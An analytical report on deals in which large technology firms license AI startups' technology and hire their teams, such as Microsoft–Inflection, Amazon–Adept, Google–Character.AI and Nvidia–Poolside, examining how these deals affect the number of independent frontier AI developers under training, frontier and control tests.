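# Licensing-and-hiring deals and the number of independent frontier AI developers

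## The deals, and what counts as an independent frontier developer

Since March 2024, some of the world's largest technology companies have licensed AI startups' technology and at the same time hired the people who built it, without buying the startups themselves. Microsoft made the first big deal of this kind with Inflection, a chatbot developer, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia followed. Several of the startups had been training large AI models of their own, so the deals bear on how many separate organisations can still build the most capable AI systems and decide for themselves how to do it. Neither a startup's continued legal existence nor its founders' departure is enough to determine whether it is still one of those organisations.

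### How a deal works

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large firm pays a startup a fee for the right to use its technology and offers jobs to its leaders and much of its technical staff. Those who accept resign from the startup and join the large firm. The large firm is called the buyer here, although in law it may have bought only the licence. The startup continues to exist as a legal entity and keeps its name, its products, ownership of its technology, and anyone who received no offer or declined one. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can license the same technology to others. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls such a deal a pracquisition, from "practically an acquisition". Other writers call it a reverse acquihire, a pseudo-acquisition or a HALO (for "hire and license out").

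Apple's deal with Huxe is among the simplest. Apple obtained a non-exclusive licence and the right to make job offers to some of Huxe's staff, according to Appleosophy's *Apple Acqui-Hires AI Startup Huxe, Bringing on Former Google Developers* (2026). Huxe, whose app turned a person's emails, calendar and news feeds into audio briefings, had raised $4.6 million and shut down in May 2026. Larger deals can include other terms. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, a developer of AI models for coding, $6 billion for a licence, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's people and invested $1 billion in the remaining company, where the three founders stayed. Google took no stake in the coding startup Windsurf when it licensed the startup's technology and hired its chief executive in 2025, according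 to the National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*.

Several more familiar transactions resemble these deals. In a full acquisition, the buyer takes over the company, including its legal entity, as Meta did with the coding software maker Conductor (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). In a minority investment, the investor gets shares, and sometimes rights over certain decisions, while the team stays where it is. In ordinary recruitment, an employer hires people one by one, pays their old employer nothing and gets no right to its technology. The word "acquihire" causes confusion because, strictly, it means a full acquisition in which the buyer purchases the whole firm to get its staff. The legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky defined it this way in 2013, in a passage that *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*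 (Competition on the Merits) repeats.

Hutchinson argues that even when the buyer mainly wants the people, it pays for a licence to buy off the startup's investors, who might otherwise accuse the founders and the board of failing in their duties. In an acquisition, shareholders split the price in proportion to their shares. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, the founders and engineers who move do best, through their new pay, while the investors get only the proceeds of the licence fee, generally far less than they would have received from a sale. Hutchinson also sees little value in the remaining company's freedom under a non-exclusive licence to license its technology to others, since the technology is worth much less to them without the engineers who made it.

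Companies also like these deals because they can close quickly. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies in the United States must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before closing them. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission's premerger office has long refused to treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset under these rules, whatever its price, and that the rules do not cover hiring. The parties therefore don't have to file or wait. Fridman (2026), writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, wants regulators to close this gap by classing the deals as asset purchases, while the International Center for Law & Economics argues in *Acquihires and Antitrust* that the concern is misplaced. The Indian Express reports in *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing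 deal with Groq* that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to escape review in its deal with the chipmaker Groq. A filing would not change the count of independent developers, which depends on where the ability to build a model ended up.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Building one begins with pre-training, usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text and other data on big clusters of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller, selected datasets to add particular skills or behaviour. Answering users' queries also takes computing power. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), identified the key inputs as compute (the chips and the capacity to run them), expertise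 and data in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Developers also need money to pay for these inputs.

Developers can take much of their data from the public web, but compute is harder to get. Poolside's founders gave their investors an unusually precise account of the difficulty, which The Next Web reported. At the end of 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They missed the deadline and lost the cluster. They estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to train a model that rivalled the frontier, but that the following year's frontier would need a cluster far more than ten times larger. They said money alone would not secure one, because data-centre space and contracted computing capacity were also scarce. The founders were explaining to their backers why they had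 stopped competing at the frontier, so they had good reason to blame the cost of compute rather than their own work. Still, Goldman (2024), in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders*, had identified the same cost two years earlier as a problem shared by startups that train models.

Fewer than 70 people built Poolside's model, according to its chief executive, Eiso Kant, and fewer than 115 worked in engineering and research altogether. A rich firm can make job offers to that many people in a week. The startup they leave will struggle to replace them nearly as quickly, and its rivals will keep improving in the meantime. The CMA reasoned that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete, and that a company's intellectual property is unlikely to keep its competitive value unless a capable team keeps developing the product. A lab that loses its team therefore still has its last model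 and the right to sell it, but only for as long as customers want that model. Investors are presumably also slower to pay for a new computing cluster when nobody who has run one is left.

The CMA concluded from this that a firm that hires a team with the relevant know-how may have taken over a business, even if it acquires nothing else. British merger law defines an enterprise by its activities, whichever legal entity carries them on. The CMA looks at whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately on the open market, and whether the old activity continues under the buyer. Microsoft objected that its recruits had resigned individually and that hiring of this sort is part of a free labour market. Whether or not the CMA is right about the law, its view is more useful for counting developers, because a registered company cannot train a model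 without a team that knows how.

The Indian Express noted that some startups become shells of their former selves after such a deal, while others keep operating and growing. Groq, for example, announced in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million. But Groq sells cloud computing services, and a company can do well in a business like that without training frontier models.

### Three tests

An independent frontier developer is an organisation that passes three tests. People often treat these tests as one, which causes most of the disagreement about how many such developers exist.

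An organisation passes the training test if it still trains its own foundation models, including pre-training. A company that only fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) for banks fails the test even if its business does well, because another developer decided what the model learned from and how capable it became.

The frontier test is whether those models are at or near the best capability of the day. The CMA used "frontier" broadly, for models that advance the state of the art, and there is no natural cutoff for "near". Because the best capability keeps improving, a lab can pass in March and fail in December with the same model. The test also measures only present capability, so a startup one good training run short of the frontier fails it. This may understate a young company's importance. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general,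 has pointed out that a startup may matter less for its current market share than for the competitor it could become.

The control test is whether another AI developer can overrule the organisation on what it trains, what it releases and how much safety work it does first. Outright ownership meets this test, so Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind count as one developer. Influence without ownership is harder to assess. In its 2024 decision the CMA treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's activities because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it the ability to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy, but the regulator left open whether the partnership itself fell under merger law. In March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the case page of its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The law firm Macfarlanes,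 in *Open and shut*, highlights one source of influence that the CMA examined, the supply of compute. Changes to the partnership had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute, which may have reduced Microsoft's ability to influence it that way.

Microsoft and OpenAI count as one developer if material influence is treated as control, but may well count as two if control requires the power to overrule. The stricter definition seems better, because startups that train large models commonly depend on a bigger firm for chips, cloud services or cash, and a test that counted none of them as independent would be of little use. It risks missing real control, though, because a supplier's leverage can become close to a veto when the customer is short of money.

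Bramble, an invented startup, has 120 employees, 80 of them researchers and engineers. It trains its own models, the latest comes within a few points of the best on most benchmarks, and the founders control the board, so Bramble passes all three tests. A large firm then pays $1 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hires 70 of the 80, including the founders. The founders give their board seats to the investors, and no other developer can overrule the new board. The latest model will stay near the frontier for some months. But the next training run will not happen, because the ten remaining researchers and engineers cannot carry it out and the new management wants them to look after customers. Although Bramble has more cash than ever, it no longer trains its own models, so it fails one of the three tests and has stopped being a frontier developer.

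Under different terms, Bramble would have failed a different test. If the buyer had hired only 20 people, Bramble might have trained a successor that came out a year behind its rivals, and it would have failed only the frontier test. If the buyer had hired ten engineers and obtained a contractual veto over releases, Bramble would still be training frontier models, but it would not be independent, because a competitor could block their release.

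### What a deal can do to the number

Bramble's fate is half of the sum, and the other half depends on the buyer. Let S be 1 if the startup passes all three tests and 0 if it does not, and let B be the same for the buyer. The deal then changes the number of independent frontier developers by

(S after − S before) + (B after − B before).

If the buyer was already a frontier developer, Bramble's exit lowers the number of independent frontier developers by one. If the buyer had no frontier models and the 70 recruits build one there, the number stays the same, but a large company with other businesses to protect has replaced a startup. If Bramble had never been close to the frontier, the same recruits could have raised the number by one by helping the buyer become a frontier developer. Apple's deal with Huxe appears to have left the number unchanged.

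The sum doesn't measure how much stronger a deal makes the buyer. A buyer that already passes all three tests counts as one developer before and after the deal, even if its rivals can no longer keep up. An early count will also tend to overstate the loss, because a startup may stop training within weeks, whereas a new team inside the buyer may need a year or more to reach the frontier.

Comparing the number of developers before and after a deal can also mislead, because the startup may have been about to drop out anyway. Poolside had lost its cluster months before it announced the deal with Nvidia, and Goldman, writing in August 2024 after the third big deal, suspected that the boom in AI startups was starting to collapse. If a startup was already about to drop out, the deal changed when it left and perhaps where its staff went. The fair comparison is with what would have happened had nobody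 made an offer. We therefore need to find out how many developers the deals removed that would otherwise have lasted, how many they created or strengthened inside the buyers, and how many new ones have appeared in the meantime.

The number of independent frontier developers might affect racing, safety agreements and control over advanced AI. The pressure on each developer to cut safety work may depend on how many rivals it has. A few developers may find it easier than many to reach a safety agreement and check that everyone keeps it. With fewer developers, fewer people decide how to train the most capable systems, when to release them and what to use them for.

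## Microsoft and Inflection: how one developer ended

The public record of Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection is unusually detailed. The CMA obtained internal documents from both companies, questioned competitors, investors and potential customers, and published its reasons at length. But it withheld the price, the number of people who moved and the size of Inflection's computing cluster. According to the case page of the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the regulator asked for comments in April, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July, cleared the deal on 4 September and published the full decision on 24 October.

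### Inflection at the start of 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the AI researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The company raised $225 million in its first funding round and $1.3 billion in June 2023. Its backers included Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, and it reached a valuation of $4 billion when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). Inflection employed about 70 people.

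Most of them worked on what Inflection called personal AI. In May 2023 the company released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion that could teach, coach and listen. Inflection promoted Pi's "EQ", meaning its more human and sympathetic way of dealing with people, and believed it led the field in this quality. The CMA knew of no objective measure of EQ, so that belief was hard to check.

Pi ran on models that Inflection had trained itself. Inflection worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build a cluster of Nvidia chips, which it described as "one of the largest computing clusters in the world". Its newest model at the time of the deal was Inflection-2.5.

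Most of the evidence that Inflection-2.5 was near the frontier comes from Inflection. When it released the model, it compared its results with those of OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was then the usual standard, and did relatively well on a range of benchmarks. It told the CMA that its models performed about as well as its competitors' on several common tests, including MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. Microsoft added that Inflection-2.5 cost less to train and run than some leading models. The CMA accepted that Pi was broadly comparable to many rivals in general intelligence and accuracy. One competitor agreed that the published scores put Inflection close to the leading chatbots, but pointed out that Inflection had released only a limited set of them and that newer models had since done as well or better. GPT-4 was a year old by March 2024 but still among the strongest models available, so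 a model close to it was then near the frontier.

It is much less clear whether Inflection could have stayed there. Microsoft believed that Inflection had not yet earned money from its products, and argued that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to fund further model development because too few people used it. Another party, whose name the CMA withheld, described difficulties in making Pi good enough to keep competing with the leading models. By the time of the deal, Inflection had taken only the first steps toward a second business, an "AI studio" that would supply its models to companies and fine-tune them for each customer.

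### The agreements of March 2024

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. It told the CMA that buying the company outright was not an option, because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and no interest in a second one, in Pi's users or in another trademark. The remaining reason for a deal was Inflection's staff and their knowledge. A letter of intent is dated 1 March 2024, and the companies announced the deal on 19 March.

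In return for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claim against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring Inflection's staff. A company that loses its whole team to a rival might otherwise sue, and so might its investors. Microsoft made the waiver a precondition of the job offers, so the employees decided individually whether to accept only after the two companies had made a deal about them.

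Microsoft then offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees and to one recruit who had not yet started. No offer depended on anyone else's acceptance. Almost the whole team moved to Microsoft, though a few people stayed or went elsewhere. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products and research, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

The licence let Microsoft use the intellectual property Inflection held on the day of the agreement, including everything relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. Microsoft said its new employees needed the licence to apply what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others.

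Two further agreements kept the remaining company going. Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also promised transition services, under which some of the people it had just hired would give Inflection engineering and technical support for a time. Inflection's new staff needed that help, which suggests that little of the old company's working knowledge had stayed behind. The credit line gave Inflection time to find another business, but it also left the company in debt to Microsoft, or at least able to borrow from it.

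The deal also gave Microsoft access to computing clusters. The CMA withheld most of the details and treated the clusters as part of the deal's overall effect, but did not rely on them for its legal conclusion. The clusters matter more for the number of developers, because a lab that loses both its trained staff and its computing capacity has to rebuild both before it can train another large model.

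The price usually given, about $650 million, comes from press reports. Observer attributes the figure to Reuters and says the money went largely to compensate investors. That price is about a sixth of Inflection's valuation the year before. The waiver supports Hutchinson's view that buyers in these deals pay partly to keep investors from objecting, since Inflection's shareholders gave up claims in return for payment.

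### A business had changed hands

The CMA first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. Microsoft argued that Inflection's real business was the AI studio. It said that Pi demonstrated the technology, that sales to companies would eventually pay for it, and that the two parts could not exist separately. Microsoft had not continued the studio. It had also not taken over Pi or its users, and Inflection could still decide what became of them. The people Microsoft had hired now worked only on Microsoft's own projects, mainly Copilot.

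The CMA looked at the team's work before and after the move. Most of Inflection's staff had been developing consumer AI, and at Microsoft they continued with the plans they had made at Inflection. Their shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working meant they could start on Microsoft's products at once, which the same number of unconnected recruits could not have done. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to make up an enterprise, with the licence as further support. The individual resignations and new contracts did not change this, because the core of the team had still moved to Microsoft.

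It concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop foundation models and chatbots. That is a finding about merger law, but it also answers much of the question of whether Inflection still counted as a developer. Inflection kept its name, models and chatbot but lost the ability to make its next model.

Under British law the CMA also had to show that the merging businesses were large enough for it to intervene. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA had to show instead that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK, and that the merger had increased that share. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Copilot and Pi each had less than 5%, or less than 10% together. ChatGPT had between 60% and 70%, and the CMA met the threshold by counting OpenAI's products as Microsoft's.

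The regulator's power to examine the deal therefore depended on its view that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI through its investment. This matters for the rest of the decision, where the regulator treats Inflection as a small rival to a group that already included the market leader.

### A weak competitor

The CMA found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition in consumer chatbots or foundation models, so it did not refer the deal for a deeper investigation.

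The regulator compared the deal's effect with what would have happened without it, which competition lawyers call the counterfactual. It assumed that the conditions before the deal would have continued, because nobody had proposed anything else. This is a legal starting point rather than a forecast. The regulator tries not to predict in detail how a company would have fared, and it expected Inflection to have serious trouble winning customers and carrying out its plans. But nobody persuaded it that Inflection was about to close. Microsoft would have had a reason to argue this, since a merger does less harm to competition if the smaller company was leaving the market anyway. Its failure to do so is weak evidence that Inflection was not about to collapse, since Microsoft may have thought it could win without the argument.

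Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the website data, far behind the ninth. Its share did not grow between January and April 2024, while visits to many of its rivals increased. These data omit people who used a chatbot through an app, and Microsoft had chosen the 14 chatbots on a best-efforts basis. But the CMA also had monthly active user figures from several companies, and it concluded from the two measures together that Inflection was small and was not gaining on its competitors. Rivals said little about Pi's emotional intelligence, often because they had never assessed it. The CMA thought rivals could readily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them.

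There was less evidence on foundation models, because Inflection had barely begun to offer its own to businesses. One potential customer had considered testing them but thought that competitors were improving faster, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could give their models a comparable personality. Another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out. Microsoft's internal documents regularly made comparisons with other suppliers of models to businesses, but hardly ever with Inflection. The CMA therefore concluded that Inflection put no strong competitive pressure on Microsoft or other suppliers, and was unlikely to do so later.

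This is good evidence that Inflection was a weak seller of AI. It is weaker evidence that Inflection was a weak developer, since a company can train a model close to the best available and still fail to find users for it, as Inflection apparently did. The CMA also considered future innovation and found that Inflection had no strong advantage there either. But the competitors and customers it consulted gave no evidence on whether Inflection could have become stronger. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers as its main assets, and one of them added its independence from the large technology groups. Inflection lost those staff in the deal, and those who moved were no longer independent of the large technology groups.

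In internal documents from late 2022 to mid-2023, a company that the CMA does not name referred a few times to Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its later documents tended to stress how the two companies differed. The early references show that at least one company once saw Inflection as a possible rival in building the most advanced systems, regardless of how many people used Pi, but they are too few and too old to show that Inflection would have become a leading lab.

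The CMA found no harm to competition, so it did not assess whether new companies would enter the market, or existing ones expand, to make up for the loss of Inflection. Its decision therefore contains no estimate of how easily such a lab could be replaced.

The merger review also did not assess safety or control over advanced AI. It looked for harm to customers, such as higher prices, lower quality or less innovation, and considered safety only as one of the qualities by which people might judge a model. Inflection was a public benefit corporation and had made public safety pledges, but under this test a separate decision-maker has no value in itself if customers have plenty of other suppliers. The deal could therefore be cleared even if it removed an independent frontier developer.

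### The remaining company

Inflection appointed Sean White, a computer scientist who had led research and development at Mozilla, as chief executive on the day the deal became public. Hoffman was the only one of the three founders who stayed, as a board member. The company turned towards business customers and announced that it would make Inflection-2.5 available to them, including through Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2024 it said it would limit free messages to Pi to reduce the strain on its chips, and would let users export their conversations.

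Two years later the company was still in business, with about 60 employees, but had raised no new money since the deal, Observer reported in August 2026. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) had launched a research unit, Inflection AI Labs. Its first experiment was Pi Journeys, a version of the chatbot for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or starting a new career. The company credited new memory and fine-tuning methods for Pi Journeys. It had also improved Pi's voice and memory and added reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools. White described the company's foundation model as an achievement from three years earlier.

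This evidence makes Inflection's return to the frontier very unlikely, though the company may still be pre-training small models. Poolside's founders needed $2 billion for a single cluster at the end of 2025, and Inflection has raised nothing for more than two years. Inflection would also need people who know how to run such a cluster, and it has lost almost everyone who had done so there. The number of staff is a smaller obstacle, since Inflection has nearly as many people as it had in 2024, and Poolside built its model with fewer than 70.

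### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft had trained language models, including the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, long before it hired Inflection's team, but it relied on OpenAI for the most capable models. The new division was meant to give Microsoft strong consumer products, and by late 2026 it was also producing a broad range of models.

Microsoft AI released seven models on 17 November 2026, according to its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). They included models for writing code, finding security flaws and editing images. Microsoft claimed that its coding model, MAI Code 2, achieved 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. It said its cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the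 cost per task. Microsoft AI also lists MAI-Thinking-1, which it describes as suited to expert reasoning on complex problems.

These are Microsoft's claims about its own products. It selected the benchmarks, and promotional discounts may explain part of the price difference, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. A model optimised for everyday coding will also do less well at advanced mathematics or scientific research. Microsoft said it was still working on a general-purpose frontier model. Suleyman, who still led Microsoft AI, described the new models as the product of a system that improves performance and price together, so he evidently expects more releases.

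### Did Microsoft replace what Inflection lost?

Before the deal, Inflection passed all three tests, though it passed the second only narrowly. It trained its own models, including pre-training. Its best model was near the frontier, according to benchmark results that mostly came from Inflection itself. Its founders also had control over what to train and release. Microsoft had invested in the company and lent it money, but the CMA found that the two businesses stopped being distinct because of the deal, which implies that it had regarded them as distinct until then.

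The remaining company may well be independent, but it fails the frontier test and probably the training test too. Inflection's contribution to the sum in the previous section therefore falls from one to zero.

The total number of frontier developers fell by one whether or not OpenAI is counted as part of Microsoft, because Microsoft's own status did not change. If OpenAI is included, Microsoft was a frontier developer before the deal and remained one. If OpenAI is separate, Microsoft had no frontier models of its own in March 2024. By November 2026 it had specialised models that, by its own account, came close to the best on some tasks, but its general-purpose frontier model was still unfinished.

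If ability in one valuable field is enough, it is reasonable to say that a coding model almost as good as Claude Opus 5.5 is near the frontier and that Microsoft has therefore replaced Inflection. But Inflection-2.5 counted as near the frontier because it did well across general tests, and it would be odd to hold its successor to a lower standard. Even if the coding model counts, the replacement took more than two and a half years, during which there was one fewer frontier developer.

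If the general-purpose model comes close to the best of its day and OpenAI is counted separately, Microsoft will have become an additional frontier developer, and the number of developers will return to its earlier level. The deal would be only part of the reason, because Microsoft had the money and computing power to assemble another team. If OpenAI is counted as part of Microsoft, the number would remain lower by one even if the model were excellent, because a group that already had frontier models would have gained another.

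## Adept, Character.AI and the deals that followed

Within five months of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon and Google each made a similar deal. In June 2024 Amazon hired most of the team at Adept, a startup building software agents for office work, and in August Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI. Both startups trained their own models, so either deal may have removed another independent frontier developer. The evidence is thinner than for Inflection and comes mainly from company statements and the press. Kazimirov (2025) compiled much of it in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a set of case studies for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that promotes competition.

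### Adept

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, started Adept in 2022 with a group of researchers from OpenAI and Google. They wanted to build an agent, software that could carry out tasks on its own by operating the programs on a worker's computer. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the example of a recruiter who asks Adept's software to find good candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database. Adept trained its own language models, as well as models that handled both images and text, which help an agent interpret a screen. The company raised more than $400 million and reached a valuation of about $1 billion, but according to Kazimirov, it never released a product to the public.

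When Adept confirmed the deal, it explained that it had chosen to focus on agents because building general intelligence as well would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". The statement appears in AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024). Adept didn't say it had run out of money, though a company in its position would have been unlikely to say so. But without a product on sale, it would have had to go back to investors for each larger model. The Batch's article states more bluntly that Adept found the cost of building foundation models unsustainable.

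Luan moved to Amazon with four other founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Accounts differ on how many others went with them. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well funded enterprise AI startup Adept* mentions "a few other employees", whereas Kazimirov and The Batch's article say that Amazon took two-thirds of the staff. An Amazon spokesperson said that about 20 people remained at Adept, according to The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). If those 20 were the remaining third, about 40 had left.

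Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, multimodal models and a few datasets, according to a staff memo from Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, reproduced in Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) puts the fee at $25 million. Kazimirov expected most of it to go to Adept's investors and a small part to keep the company running. Even if the investors had received the whole fee, it would have covered only about 6% of what Adept had raised. Haekens mentions reports that investors would recover some of their money, but no amount has become public.

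The remaining staff planned to keep building agents with Adept's existing models. Kazimirov doubted that they could, because those models were already obsolete and the company had lost most of the people able to replace them. He thought Adept would have to switch to an open model or rent one from Amazon. By August 2025 only four people still worked at Adept, according to a Bloomberg report that Haekens cites, and nobody seemed to be in charge. Four people could not train a competitive foundation model, even with a computing cluster.

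At Amazon, the team kept working on agents. In December 2024, Amazon opened the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, led by Luan, to develop basic capabilities for its Nova models. Luan's team was responsible for Nova Act, Amazon's technology for building agents. In February 2026, less than two years after joining Amazon, Luan announced that he was leaving "to cook up something new". Bishop (2026), in *Head of Amazon's AGI lab is leaving*, described this as the latest in a series of departures by people who had come from Adept.

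Adept passed the training test before the deal and fails it now, but it is doubtful whether it ever passed the frontier test. Adept and Amazon both called Adept's models "state-of-the-art", but both had an interest in making the deal look good. Inflection had at least published benchmark scores that competitors could dispute. Kazimirov describes Adept's models as more task-focused and business-oriented than those of Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI. A model could be among the best at reading screens and still be far behind on general tests.

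### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind virtually every major language model. At Google he and Daniel De Freitas worked on the conversational models Meena and LaMDA, but Google would not release the resulting chatbot, and in 2021 they left to found Character.AI. Its users could talk with artificial versions of real or fictional characters, or invent their own. Shazeer had ambitions beyond entertainment. When the Google deal was announced, Goldman recalled that he had told Forbes the company's new models would bring it closer to artificial general intelligence.

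Character.AI trained the models behind its characters. It raised $193 million, most of it in March 2023, when investors valued the company at $1 billion although it had no revenue. Later that year it discussed another round at a valuation of more than $5 billion, with Google rumoured to be the investor, but it never happened. Other companies were launching chatbot companions, and Goldman saw few barriers to more companies doing the same.

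Under the agreement of 2 August 2024, Google hired both founders and 30 members of the research team, out of a staff of about 130, and received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's current language models. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that most employees would stay to work on the product, with the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, as interim chief executive. Character.AI therefore kept about three-quarters of its staff but lost the ability to train frontier models, which depended on the researchers. The share of staff who leave in these deals, which press reports often give, is a poor guide to what the startup can still do.

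Character.AI's investors did much better than Adept's. They received about $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the 2023 round. The whole deal is usually put at $2.7 billion, about half of a valuation that was discussed a year earlier but at which no one had invested. Character.AI also bought back some of the shares of the employees who stayed, and the licence fee gave it money to keep operating.

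Both companies attributed the change to the enormous cost of developing leading models and the difficulty of keeping up. Character.AI first announced that it would put more resources into post-training, which refines a model after pre-training, "with the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs", according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. It did not explicitly say that it would stop making its own models, but two months later the Financial Times reported that it had. Character.AI turned to open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which it could fine-tune for its characters. A company can run a good business this way, but it does not pass the training test.

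Within three weeks of the deal, Shazeer was a technical co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. His task was to improve Google's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer* (2026) credits him with a key part in helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* holds that Google's reasoning models still lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts may be right, since Gemini could have improved a great deal and still trailed in reasoning. Nobody outside Google can separate Shazeer's contribution from that of everyone else who worked on Gemini.

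On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI to research methods of building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). His move changed the balance between two frontier developers but not their number, and Character.AI gained nothing from it. Luan and Shazeer both left the buyers within two years, but neither returned to the company he had founded, which by then had no research programme for him to lead.

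A strict reading of the frontier test excludes Character.AI as of August 2024. The company had attracted a lively young audience, but people may enjoy talking to a fictional character even if the underlying model does poorly in mathematics or programming. Inflection was in some ways the reverse, with good benchmark scores and few users. Character.AI's ambitions and its founders' reputation make it plausible that the company could have trained a frontier model, but they do not show that it had.

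### Buying a team or removing a rival

Kazimirov calls these transactions quasi-mergers and asks whether they are synergistic, meaning the team achieves more inside the buyer than it would have alone, or cooptive, meaning the buyer stops a young company from becoming a threat. He thinks large firms can coopt a startup by using their contacts among venture capitalists to present themselves as its natural buyer, by investing in it to gain influence, or by weakening it through restrictions on something it needs, such as computing power.

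Intentions are hard to prove, so Kazimirov looks at what the buyer did with the engineers and their technology afterwards. In what economists call a killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the work it has bought. Amazon instead set Adept's team to work on agents, which Adept had been trying to build, and Google put Character.AI's researchers on its most important models. The high price for Character.AI could equally reflect a wish to remove a competitor or Google's desire to get Shazeer back, knowing that he had other choices.

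The three startups that made these deals in 2024 all stopped competing in foundation models and moved to applications. Kazimirov sees this as part of a wider strategy by the large firms, but he concedes that Inflection may have been falling behind and that Adept's prospects were doubtful before its deal with Amazon. *Tech giants forge strategic partnerships to secure talent and technology without acquisitions*, another article in The Batch, presents the deals partly as a relief for the startups, which could reward their investors and escape the expense of building leading models.

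The buyer's motive makes little difference to the number of developers. A lab that stops training models has left the frontier whether its buyer wanted to hire the engineers or to eliminate a competitor. The motive would matter more in deciding whether to blame the buyer or whether a regulator should have intervened.

### Poolside and Nvidia's open models

Among the later targets, Poolside most resembled the startups of 2024. Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and Eiso Kant founded it in 2023 to train models that write code. Its Laguna models were small enough to run on a single Nvidia processor, according to JawaPos' *Nvidia Gandeng Poolside dalam Kesepakatan USD 6 Miliar* (2026).

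In August 2026, Nvidia made a deal with Poolside that combined a $6 billion licence to its model-building software with 109 job offers and a $1 billion investment. Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, Poolside would pass the licence fee on to them by the end of 2027.

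Nvidia's investment valued Poolside at $12 billion before the new money, four times its 2025 valuation. This looks odd for a company about to lose most of its engineers. Part of the explanation may be that the $12 billion includes the licence fee Poolside was about to receive. If so, investors valued everything else, including the founders' plans and any technology Poolside can still license, at about $6 billion.

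The engineers are to work on Nemotron, the family of open-weight models Nvidia has developed since 2023. Inc. Russia reported that Nvidia wants to build one of the strongest open-weight models in the world, able to compete with those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. It is still far from that goal. The Nemotron model it released in early August 2026 had 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and used 3 billion of them at a time. The largest model of the next generation, Nemotron 4, should have at least a trillion.

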